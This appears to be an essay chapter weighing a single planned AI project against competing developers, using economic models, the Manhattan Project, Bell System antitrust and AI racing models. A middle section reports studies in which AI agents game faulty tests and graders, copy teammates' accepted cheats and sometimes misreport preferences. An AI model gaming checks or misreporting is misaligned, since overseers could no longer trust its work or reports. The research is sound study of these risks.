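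In many countries the state pays the lawyers on both sides, so this kind of rivalry doesn't require separate owners. A planner could likewise give its teams conflicting goals and let users choose among their models. But it would have to pick goals whose biases cancel, without knowing exactly what users value. If it rewarded every team by the same learned score, they would all optimise for the same errors in that score.

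Rewarding teams for each user they win would avoid a single score but bring back the problem with the sales pitches. The planner could instead reward them based on what buyers think a month later, when they know whether the watch case is really silicone. A separate company could train its models that way too, but in the meantime it might lose sales to rivals with more persuasive pitches.

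## Honest reports and failing teams inside a single project

A planner with several teams depends on what they tell it. Some of their knowledge is tacit and never reaches the planner. The rest may arrive distorted, because a team that exaggerates its needs can get more compute. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, describes the planner's dilemma between issuing detailed orders, which require accurate reports, and leaving decisions to managers, who then need a reason to decide well. Competing developers have the same problem internally. Groves and Loeb (1979), in *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, studied how headquarters can get accurate information from a large firm's divisions.

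### Two teams bid for compute

Suppose the coding assistant and the translator from the earlier example belong to two teams in a single project. Each team has a manager whose bonus rises with the value of her own service. Only the managers now know that one more unit of compute is worth 12 − 0.1x dollars in coding and 8 − 0.1y dollars in translation. If both tell the truth, the planner can choose the best split, 70 units for coding and 30 for translation.

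The translation manager can do better by claiming that her units are worth 12 − 0.1y. The planner then splits the compute evenly. Translation's value rises from $195 to $275 and coding's falls from $595 to $475, so the project loses $40. The coding manager can respond by adding $4 to her own claim, which restores the split of 70 and 30. But both managers now have a reason to claim even more, and the planner can no longer learn anything from their reports.

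One remedy is to pay every manager a share of the whole project's profit. Groves notes that this requires little information from headquarters, but it spreads the cost of one manager's bad decisions over everyone. In a project with 100 equal shares, a manager who wastes $100 loses only $1 herself.

### Paying for the truth

Groves found a payment that rewards honest reporting while each manager still bears the results of her own decisions. She keeps the value of her own service and receives a payment equal to the value the other teams report, minus a fee that her report cannot change. If the fee equals the value the other teams could have produced without her, then on net she pays for the value her team takes from them.

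With all 100 units, coding would produce $700. It produces $595 when translation takes 30 units, so translation pays the difference of $105.

| | Honest report | Exaggerated report |
|---|---|---|
| Units for translation | 30 | 50 |
| Value of translation | $195 | $275 |
| Charge for coding's loss | $105 | $225 |
| Left for translation | $90 | $50 |

The lie brings in $80 of extra value but adds $120 to the charge. More generally, the manager receives her own true value plus everyone else's reported value, minus a fixed amount. The planner chooses the split with the highest total reported value, so if she reports honestly, it chooses the split that gives her the most. Honesty is her best choice under this scheme whatever the others report, according to *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* (Cohen and Loeb, 1984), whereas under profit sharing it is best only if the others are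 honest too. Both results assume that managers don't mind hard work.

The charge works like a price per unit, but it differs between teams. Translation pays $3.50 a unit. Coding pays $125 for its 70 units, or about $1.79 each, because its presence reduces what translation produces from $320 to $195. With thousands of tiny teams, each would pay close to the shadow price of $5 a unit, as in a competitive market.

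The planner now holds $230 in charges, but it cannot hand the money back to the teams without giving managers a reason to lie. If it returned half to each team, the translation manager would end up with $205 by reporting honestly and about $229 by claiming that her units are worth 9 − 0.1y, because the false claim would raise both teams' charges and she would get half of the larger total. The planner therefore has to keep the money or spend it on something the teams don't care about. Groves avoids this problem by treating payments as marks of success, which need not add up to any particular sum. But marks motivate managers only if they lead to something valuable, such as promotion, and a project can offer only a limited number of promotions.

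Groves also assumes that managers choose their reports independently. If the two managers talk first, the coding manager can claim to have no use for more than 70 units, and the translation manager no use for more than 30. According to these reports, neither team deprives the other of anything, so both charges fall to zero. Neither manager would gain by breaking the agreement. The split happens to be right in this case, but the planner loses its $230 and no longer knows what another unit would be worth to either team.

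### Good results and harder targets

Teams know that a planner who allocates compute every year learns from each year's results. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current performance to help set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. A factory manager who beats this year's target gets a harder one next year, so she may hold back. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

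For example, a team might earn $10,000 for every percentage point by which it cuts costs beyond its target, and each new target might be halfway between the old target and the latest result. One extra point earns the team $10,000 now, but raises next year's target by half a point, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. The team therefore loses $5,000 next year, $2,500 the year after, and eventually a total of $10,000. If it discounts future money by 10% a year, it would value the extra point at only about $1,700.

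The planner could promise not to change targets, but would be tempted to break the promise once it saw what the team could do. Bhaskar notes in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that capitalist firms also have this problem, for instance after they install new equipment.

Competition for workers can largely remove the ratchet effect. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran an experiment in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Workers restricted their output substantially when there was no competition in the labour market. With competition, the effect nearly disappeared, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. An able AI researcher whose employer keeps demanding more can now move to a rival developer. If there were only one project, her only alternatives would be jobs outside frontier AI, so the project would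 have more trouble getting her to show what she can do.

### Why a single funder rescues failing projects

Planned economies also struggled to stop funding failing firms. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a *soft budget constraint*, meaning that a firm can overspend because it expects someone to cover its losses. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) explains how this can arise even when the funder cares only about profit.

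In a simplified version of their main model, every stage of a project costs $10 million. Good projects finish in one stage and make a profit. Bad ones need a second stage and return $15 million, $5 million less than they cost. The funder cannot tell them apart until it has paid for the first stage. By then, another $10 million will bring in $15 million, so finishing a bad project loses less than abandoning it. A team leader who gains from finishing any project can foresee this, and so proposes even a bad one. The funder would be better off if it could commit to refusing the second payment, because the leader would not start a project that was sure to be abandoned.

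Now suppose two investors have $10 million each, so a bad project needs money from both. The return depends on how carefully the first investor supervises the work. It supervises less carefully if it has to share the return, and the second investor cannot check how carefully it supervises. If this lowers the expected return to $9 million, the second investor refuses to invest and the project ends. Ending the project gives up the chance to recover some of the first $10 million, but it deters leaders from proposing bad projects.

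The rescues also make prices less effective inside a project. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, argued that firms with soft budgets respond less to prices, which causes inefficiency and sometimes excess demand. In the compute example, if the translation team expects the planner to refund half its bill, it requests compute as if the price were half as high. The price that balances supply and demand rises from $5 to $6.67, nearly 17 units of compute move from coding to translation, and the total value falls by about $28.

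A planner who cannot credibly threaten to stop a project later has to screen proposals more carefully beforehand. Maskin and Xu say that such screening works relatively well when the science is understood, as in Soviet aerospace, and badly when it is new, as in early Soviet computing. AI research includes both kinds of project. A larger version of a known model is easier to judge in advance than an untried training method.

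### Forgiving finance in competitive AI development

Customers can end a failing product by cancelling their subscriptions, without anyone at the company admitting a mistake. Investors can end it by not joining the next funding round. Having several investors makes this easier, because they may have different information and be unable to agree on a rescue.

But competitive AI development does not always work this way. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs can keep paying for a disappointing project. Once a parent has funded half of it, the parent has the same reason to continue that the single funder has in the model. An investor with a large stake in an independent developer may also put in more money to protect its earlier investment. Governments rescue private firms as well. Maskin and Xu cite the American government's bailouts during the crises at savings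 and loan associations and at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. A government might do the same for an AI company it considers vital to national security, although rivals could still take the company's customers while it recovered.

A planner's budget might also be harder than the simple model suggests. Maskin and Xu describe work by Berglof and Roland in which a bank can fund new projects instead of rescues. If a new project would return $18 million on $10 million, the bank will prefer it to a rescue that returns $15 million. Frontier developers are short of chips, so a single project with plenty of promising ideas would have good reason to stop weak ones. The danger that it would keep funding weak ones would be greater if new ideas were scarce, or if the planner were a government that wanted to protect jobs.

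Splitting the budget between separate funding boards could help. Maskin and Xu report an argument that China hardened budgets by moving fiscal authority to local governments, which had too little money to rescue every loss-making firm. This could work in a single project only if the boards believed that the planner would never top up their budgets.

### When the teams are AI agents

A project staffed largely by AI might avoid some of these problems. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* points out that a firm can ask its divisions for the truth if they don't care how it divides the resource. An AI agent with no stake in its team's compute would have no reason to exaggerate, and one scored only on today's task would have no reason to hold back to keep next year's target low. But developers train agents to score well on tasks, and more compute often helps.

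In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested whether language models report their preferences honestly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played five applicants, such as job seekers, who each wanted one of five places. Every applicant knew everyone's preferences and submitted a ranking, which did not have to be truthful.

Under *random serial dictatorship*, applicants choose in random order, and each gets the best remaining place on its list. Under *deferred acceptance*, applicants apply to companies in order of preference. Each company keeps its best applicant so far and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. Both rules are *strategy-proof* for applicants, meaning no applicant can gain by lying. A modified version of deferred acceptance gives applicants better places but sometimes lets them gain by lying.

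| Rule | Can a lie pay? | Honest rankings by AI | Honest rankings by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
| Modified deferred acceptance | Sometimes | 87% | about 70% |

The human figures come from earlier experiments, and the experiments on the first rule used different instructions. The models' honesty depended on the rule. Under the Boston rule, where a company's first acceptance is final and a false ranking can secure a better place, they often lied, and the liars often gained. Even under another strategy-proof rule, which is more complicated, Gemini was usually honest only 70% to 90% of the time, possibly because it misunderstood the procedure.

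The matching rules also did better than leaving the agents to bargain. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result, in which no applicant and company would both prefer each other to the matches they got, at least 86% of the time in every setting. When the researchers paired agents at random to negotiate, results were stable only 60% of the time even in the best setting. Agents who could choose whom to talk to did better than those paired at random, and in a few settings did as well as deferred acceptance, but usually did worse.

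A planner could therefore expect honest rankings from AI teams if its rule were simple and left no reward for lying. But rankings, like users' comparisons of chatbot answers, leave out how strongly a team wants something. Suppose the two teams took turns, in random order, claiming from the 100 units of compute. If coding went first, it would take all 100, for a value of $700. If translation went first, it would take 80 and leave 20 for coding, for a total value of $540. The average is $620, well below the $790 that a Groves payment would achieve. Hoshino and colleagues did not test Groves payments, which are harder to understand than taking turns.

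### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Honest requests for compute are not much use if teams cheat on their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. Their instructions prohibited tricks to get past the test and told them to report any task they could not complete.

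Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a file of their teammates' submissions. A program labelled code in this file "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

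Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but not in the first team trial, where 33% of agents cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. A further experiment traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and instructions without the sentence.

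Catching cheats did not fully deter other agents. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was marked as accepted.

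In both Vaid's results and the matching study, the models tended to do what the system rewarded. Applicants in the matching study got the best places by ranking honestly, while in Vaid's results cheating got code past the faulty test. Groves payments would also reward cheating if a planner measured each team's value with a test that its agents could fool. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

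All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so the rates may differ elsewhere. But cheating has also spread among agents doing mathematics. The technology site tbreak describes a September 2026 study in which a group of AI agents genuinely solved 37 problems before one found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and the group got the remaining 34 problems past the grader in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

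A planner could limit the spread of cheating by replacing agents often. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. A planner could also use several different models, or keep separate files for separate groups of teams. Separate files would also slow the sharing of useful discoveries, one of the main advantages of a single project. Competing developers already keep their internal work apart, so a cheat in one company's files is less likely to reach another's.

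## Research under one controller and under rivalry

Developers that keep their work secret repeat each other's experiments, including the ones that fail. A single project could run each experiment once and tell every team the result. But it could also put its whole budget into the wrong idea, with nobody outside the project to try a different one.

### Too much research and too little

Competition can produce too little research, as in the earlier example of a company that turned down a worthwhile project because most of the savings would have gone to its rivals. It can also produce too much, because part of what a successful product earns is business taken from older products, which benefits its developer but not society.

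A monopolist has no rivals to take business from, and it may hold back good products to protect its old ones. Economists call this reluctance the *replacement effect*. Suppose one company sells the only coding assistant. A better version would cost $50 million to develop and create $60 million more value than the old one. The company could collect only $30 million of that, so it keeps selling the old version. A newcomer with no old version to protect would develop the better one if it could win $80 million of business, mostly from the existing assistant, and society would gain $10 million.

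The newcomer can also have an incentive to invest when doing so makes society worse off. If the new assistant created only $20 million more value but could still bring the newcomer $60 million of business, the newcomer would spend the $50 million anyway and society would lose $30 million.

A planner that counted everyone's gains would develop the first assistant and reject the second. But it would have to know what each product was worth before anyone had used it. A learned objective would help little, because its data come from products that already exist. The newcomer has to guess too, but it can act on its guess without the planner's agreement.

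### Three methods for one problem

Suppose three methods might solve a research problem. Each costs $10 million and has a 0.4 chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.6³, or 0.216, so the chance that at least one works is 0.784. If three rivals all back the same method, they spend $30 million for a 0.4 chance of success. A planner who spends $30 million trying all three methods has a 0.784 chance, the most that three rivals could achieve.

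However, rivals may spread out without a planner. Suppose the solution is worth $100 million, split equally among those who find it. If all three rivals back the same method, each can expect about $13 million. A rival who switches to an unused method can expect about $29 million, because it will often win alone. Crowding is more likely when one method looks much better than the rest. In this example, no rival would leave the favourite for a method with less than an 18% chance of success.

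The planner also has to decide how many methods to fund. The table adds more methods with the same cost and chance of success.

| Methods funded | Chance that at least one works | Expected value added by the last method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $40.0 million |
| 2 | 64% | $24.0 million |
| 3 | 78% | $14.4 million |
| 4 | 87% | $8.6 million |
| 5 | 92% | $5.2 million |

A fourth method would add less than the $10 million it costs, so the planner should stop at three. In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, similarly found that the value of extra attempts falls quickly after three or four (recounted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

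Richard Nelson, one of those economists, argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) that the case for parallel work is clearest when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. He proposed starting several designs and dropping the weaker ones as estimates improved.

Nelson's case also depended on urgency. Instead of running the three methods in parallel, a planner could try them one after another and stop at the first success. The chance of success would still be 78%, but the average cost would fall from $30 million to $19.6 million. If each attempt took a year, a successful search would take about eight months longer on average. When time was not short, Nelson preferred more background research before development began.

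These calculations assume that the methods fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that no known method can work, and that otherwise each has an 80% chance of working. Each method still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the three works is now slightly under 50%.

A planner can match competing developers who spread their research across different methods, but only if it funds methods it thinks will probably fail. A committee that trusts its own estimates may see this as waste. Under competition, an outsider with an unpopular method needs to convince only one investor.

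### The race to make a uranium bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a single project that funded several methods. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the type needed for a bomb, and by 1941 scientists had identified seven ways to separate it. In the spring of 1942 James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, warned that dropping any of the five methods then under consideration might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". General Leslie Groves, who took charge later that year, put two of them into production. One used magnets, and the other, gaseous diffusion, forced uranium gas through a porous barrier. The project also made plutonium in case uranium failed.

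Bomb design followed the same policy. The laboratory at Los Alamos gave priority to a gun that fired one piece of material into another. A smaller group worked on *implosion*, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides.

As Lenfle describes it, the project had a gun design for a bomb by the summer of 1944, but neither separation method had enriched enough uranium for it. The project also had plutonium, but new measurements showed that a plutonium gun would never work, and no other design was ready. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. He also suggested adding a third separation method, thermal diffusion, which the project had discarded at the start. The Navy had continued to work on it independently in a small programme.

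Groves had a thermal diffusion plant built within months. The project used the three methods in sequence rather than racing them against each other. Thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and electromagnetic separation completed the enrichment. A single controller could arrange this easily, but three companies competing for one contract would have had little reason to pass partly enriched uranium to each other.

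The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* concludes that all three plants were needed to produce enough uranium for the war's one uranium bomb. But the third, which used thermal diffusion, saved only about a week, according to an estimate in a history from the Y-12 plant, which housed the magnets. Implosion, the backup bomb design, mattered much more, because the plutonium would have been useless without it.

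The rivalry between methods ended soon after the war. By September 1945 gaseous diffusion cost a twentieth as much to run as the magnets, and the government decided that month to close the thermal diffusion plant. Many of the magnet units had shut by the end of 1946, according to the National Park Service. These closures were sensible as long as the planner knew all the options worth having. But when a planner drops a method, it also stops collecting the evidence that could show it was wrong. The Army had stopped supporting gas centrifuges in January 1944 because the prototype used too much energy and kept breaking down, according to the Nuclear Museum. Soviet and European engineers later made centrifuges work, and these eventually replaced gaseous diffusion.

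The project was also unusual in how little cost mattered. Groves wanted to pursue both a good method and a promising one because time was more important than money. A planner with a fixed budget and no deadline would find it harder to justify the backups.

### Rival laboratories with one paymaster

Governments have also set up lasting rivalries between organisations. In 1952 the United States founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, after the physicist Edward Teller and others complained that Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. Livermore's first tests failed, but it went on to design the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. Both laboratories still exist and review each other's work.

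The Soviet Union had several competing aircraft design bureaus. Two of them, Mikoyan-Gurevich and Yakovlev, flew their first jet fighters on the same day in April 1946. Both aircraft went into production, and the bureaus outlasted the Soviet Union.

A planner can evidently keep rivals going for decades. It is harder to tell how much the rivalry added, since nobody knows what Los Alamos would have done with Livermore's budget. Livermore may have survived its early failures because its funder was patient, or because it had the kind of soft budget that let failing Soviet firms survive. And when rivals share a funder, an idea that the funder rejects still can't get funding elsewhere.

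### Intel with and without AMD

In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) built a mathematical model of the market for computer processors, about 95% of which were sold by Intel and AMD. They fitted the model to prices, quality, sales and research spending from 1993 to 2004. They then simulated the industry without AMD and, separately, under a planner who maximised the combined benefit to buyers and firms.

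| Who runs the industry | Research spending per quarter | Chance of a step up in top quality each quarter | Total benefit, compared with the planner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $830 million | 60% | 92.9% |
| Intel alone | $1,672 million | 62% | 94.0% |
| Planner | $6,672 million | 87% | 100% |

Without AMD, Intel would have improved its processors 4.2% faster than the two companies did together. Processors last for years, so a monopolist has to compete with the ones it has already sold and can charge more when it gives people a reason to upgrade. But prices would have been 50% higher, and buyers would have lost about $12 billion a year. Total benefit is slightly higher under the monopoly only because that measure counts a dollar of Intel's profit the same as a dollar saved by a buyer.

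The planner does much better than either, and spends eight times as much on research as Intel and AMD together. This calculation is for an ideal planner and assumes it knows how much buyers value quality and how research spending improves processors, both of which a real planner would have to learn.

Whether monopoly or competition produces more innovation depends on the industry. In further simulations, two companies innovated more than one when buyers cared strongly about quality and little about price. A steady flow of new buyers also favoured competition, because the monopolist then had less need to sell upgrades. Both conditions fit the market for frontier AI better than they fit processors in the 1990s. But when products wore out faster, innovation fell more under competition than under monopoly, and AI customers mostly rent access by the month instead of owning a lasting product. The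 small advantage that Goettler and Gordon found for an Intel monopoly is therefore weak evidence about which arrangement would produce better AI.

### Rushed work in structural biology

Rivalry can also change how carefully people do research. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database, which scores every structure on objective measures such as the finest detail the experiment could detect. Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential by predicting, from facts known before it began, how often other scientists would cite the result.

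Protein research projects with high potential (the 90th percentile) were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams than those with low potential (the 10th percentile). Scientists finished the high-potential projects more than two months sooner, but the quality of their initial work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Quality might fall with potential because important proteins are harder to study. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to study a wide variety of proteins, and who cared less about publishing first. About 20% of these groups' structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. The quality of these groups' structures fell less as a protein's potential rose, as we would expect if racing caused the decline.

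Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project with preliminary results. Those told that another team was probably working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they were probably alone. The group told of a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, which lowered an index of careful work by 3.4%. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed responded similarly.

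The publicly funded groups are a rough stand-in for a planner who wants knowledge and does not care who gets the credit. If everyone had worked as they did, the initial versions of the highest-potential structures would have been more than half a standard deviation better. Later teams made up most of this gap, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 a structure.

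That estimate counts all its repeat structures as the result of racing, but some teams would probably have repeated the work anyway. It also omits the benefit of getting a usable result months earlier. A rough structure is often good enough to show what a protein does, though not to design a drug.

Racing is less wasteful when later researchers can build on hurried work than when they have to start again. In AI research, engineers can patch rushed software, but if they find a serious flaw in the training data after a large run, they may have to pay for the run twice. A planner that took an extra month over such a run could save money, even leaving aside any danger to the public.

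### Opening up the Bell System

The Bell System is the closest historical parallel to a single project run by a company. It controlled most American telephone services, made its own equipment and owned Bell Laboratories, whose researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell. The US government intervened twice, and economists have measured how innovation changed after each intervention.

In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free. The settlement did not break up the company. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, and compared this with citations of similar patents from other owners. Citations of Bell's patents rose by 17% over five years. Most of the increase came from start-ups and individual inventors, whose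 citations rose by 32%, against about 6% for large, established companies.

None of this extra innovation took place in telephone equipment, the industry the case was about. Anyone could now use Bell's inventions, but a newcomer with a better telephone had almost nobody to sell it to, because Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by others.

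In January 1984 the second intervention removed that obstacle by making the local telephone companies independent of the rest of Bell and free to buy from anyone. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the breakup, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from the comparison, with a margin of error from 7% to 31%.

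Bell's own patents fell by about 24%, but the number of its most important inventions did not. Other companies more than made up for the loss. They also tried a wider range of ideas, since the number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent rose by 8.9%. Patents are an imperfect measure, because companies can file more of them without inventing more, but research spending in the industry also jumped after the breakup. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise in oil patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

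These results look worse for a single controller than the Intel simulation does. One likely reason is that Goettler and Gordon compared one company with two, while the Bell breakup let anyone with an idea enter the market. The number of manufacturers of telephone equipment and related products rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. The breakup also ended practices that a well-meaning planner might never have adopted. Bell had a commercial reason to keep outsiders away from its customers, but a planner with a broader objective could let them in.

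### Pooled compute, copied models and departing researchers

The most obvious gain from a single AI project would come from pooling compute. Suppose five developers each use 20 units of compute on experiments, and half of that goes to experiments that all five run. Together they use 100 units to learn what a pool could learn with 60. The other 40 could go to new experiments, serving customers or safety research. The real overlap is hard to judge from outside because developers rarely publish their failures. Some repetition is useful, since a second team may catch the first team's mistakes.

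Pooling research would save less if it discouraged people from trying unusual ideas. After 1956 Bell had to share what it knew, but this did not increase innovation in markets where Bell controlled access to customers. Sharing could fail in the same way if a single AI project published every discovery but controlled all the chips and customers. If developers stayed separate and shared their research results, they would keep some of the saving without closing the market to newcomers.

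Developers already share some knowledge against their will. In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, copying some of its abilities without repeating all the research. This reduces the reward for building the strongest model, but it also helps weaker developers keep competing. Goettler and Gordon found a similar trade-off in processors. When companies could not learn from each other at all, the one that fell far enough behind gave up, and the leader then innovated more slowly. When they could copy a great deal, the leader had less to gain from pulling ahead. Two companies innovated more than a monopolist only when copying was moderate.

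A planner could spread abilities among its own teams without distillation, and it could reward a discovery without keeping it secret. It would still have to decide how much to reward the team that made the discovery, and competition sets that reward poorly when copying is easy. A national planner also could not stop foreign developers from copying any model it offered to the public.

Researchers who leave take knowledge with them too. Watzinger and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who traced the growth of Silicon Valley partly to Bell's generous licensing and to the people who left Bell Laboratories. One of them, William Shockley, founded a semiconductor company in Palo Alto. Anthropic also began when a group of researchers left OpenAI. Such departures can duplicate work and add a competitor to a race, but they also let someone test an idea or a way of running a laboratory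 that the old employer rejected.

A single project would close off that route, but its planner could set aside some chips for proposals its leaders had rejected and let a separate board choose among them. The Navy filled this role by accident during the Manhattan Project, when it kept working on thermal diffusion after the main project had abandoned it.

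## Why competing developers move faster

Structural biologists did worse work when they raced each other, but later teams could repair most of the damage. AI developers that race could cause irreparable harm. That harm would also fall on their rivals and the public, so each developer has less reason to be careful than developers have as a group.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this worry into a model that later work builds on. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams and greater hostility between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. In 2026 economists tried to work out how much faster rivals go, and why.

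### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks what would persuade a developer to take one month longer. In the model, three identical developers each choose a fixed share of their compute to devote to capability research during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business of a certain value and has a chance of winning commercial leadership as a prize. Developers that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

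Delay can reduce the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of this research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. But delay also means more months with models that are already dangerous. The net effect is V, the *value of a month*, which is how much the total hazard over the whole period falls for each extra month that every developer takes. If V is 1%, each extra month lowers the total by 0.01. If nobody learned anything from safety research, V would be negative because delay would only add danger.

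Suppose each of three developers has a business worth $100 billion and an equal chance of winning a $300 billion prize. Each then has $200 billion at stake. If one developer delays by a month and the others don't, it loses about $0.5 billion because its money arrives later, at a discount rate of 0.25% a month. Its chance of winning the prize also falls from 33.3% to 31.7%, which costs it about $5 billion. These losses total 2.75% of its stake, so the delay has to reduce the total hazard by at least 0.0275. But a delay by one developer removes only a third as much hazard as a delay by all three, so V has to be at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

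The general formula uses the number of developers N, the monthly discount rate r, the value of a head start k, and the prize's share p of everything the developers have at stake. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^k. When all are level, a month's delay lowers a developer's chance of the prize by k × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by the developer's stake gives a loss of k(N − 1)p/N. The developer accepts the delay if

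V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)p/N

and multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p

In the example, k is 0.075 and p is 0.5, because the prize is $300 billion out of $600 billion. The right-hand side is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

A common rule delays everyone equally, so nobody's odds of winning change and the whole reduction in hazard counts. The developers as a group should accept another month whenever

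V ≥ r

or 0.25%, a hurdle 33 times lower. If the chance of catastrophe were 75%, racing developers would refuse an extra month unless it lowered that chance to about 72.8%. A common rule would accept a month that lowered it only to 74.94%.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In Gan's main calibration, V shrinks as research slows down, so each arrangement keeps slowing until V has fallen to its hurdle.

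| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with the prize decided by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is almost entirely assumptions. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as the group's judgements. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend 50% of their compute on capability research, and chooses k to produce that share. The calculation therefore shows how strongly the prize must reward speed for developers to race even when they know they face a 75% risk. A one-year head start has to multiply a developer's odds against a rival by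 about 2.5. The calculation cannot show that competition makes developers race, because it assumes that they do. Real developers might have a simpler reason to hurry, such as believing that the risk is much lower.

The common rule's share, though only 0.06%, is enough to finish the work because the model assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do. By month 69 they have about 2,900 times as much as they started with. In practice, developers pay for new chips partly with money from customers and investors who expect better models, so nearly halting capability research might slow that growth. Milder limits reduce the risk less. If every developer held capability research to 10% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would be 52%, and the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose is looser still.

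Racing developers face a higher hurdle for two reasons. Each ignores the harm its speed does to the other two, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the hurdle, and each wants the prize, which adds 7.5 points. If the prize went to a random developer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If instead each developer counted all the hazard its own research creates but still wanted the prize, the chance would fall to 33%, and the prize would account for the remaining 39% of the gap. The prize's share depends on which cause is removed first because the two causes reinforce each other. Gan's average for that share over both orders is 65%.

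### Restraint by one developer

If one company slows down alone, most of the danger remains. When one of the three developers cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, because an extra month of speed gains them slightly less when one competitor is barely competing. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. With a smaller prize or more developers, the others could respond to a small cut by speeding up.

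A voluntary promise by all three would not last either, since each would gain by breaking it. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026 does not limit speed, so it does not change the hurdle.

More or better safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, but developers offset part of the gain by moving faster. In the baseline, they devote 5% of compute to safety research. If a regulator raised this to 25%, racing developers would use all the remaining compute for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, it would be about 4%. If developers instead learned 25% more from each month of safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% at the old pace. But they would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so it would fall only to 66%.

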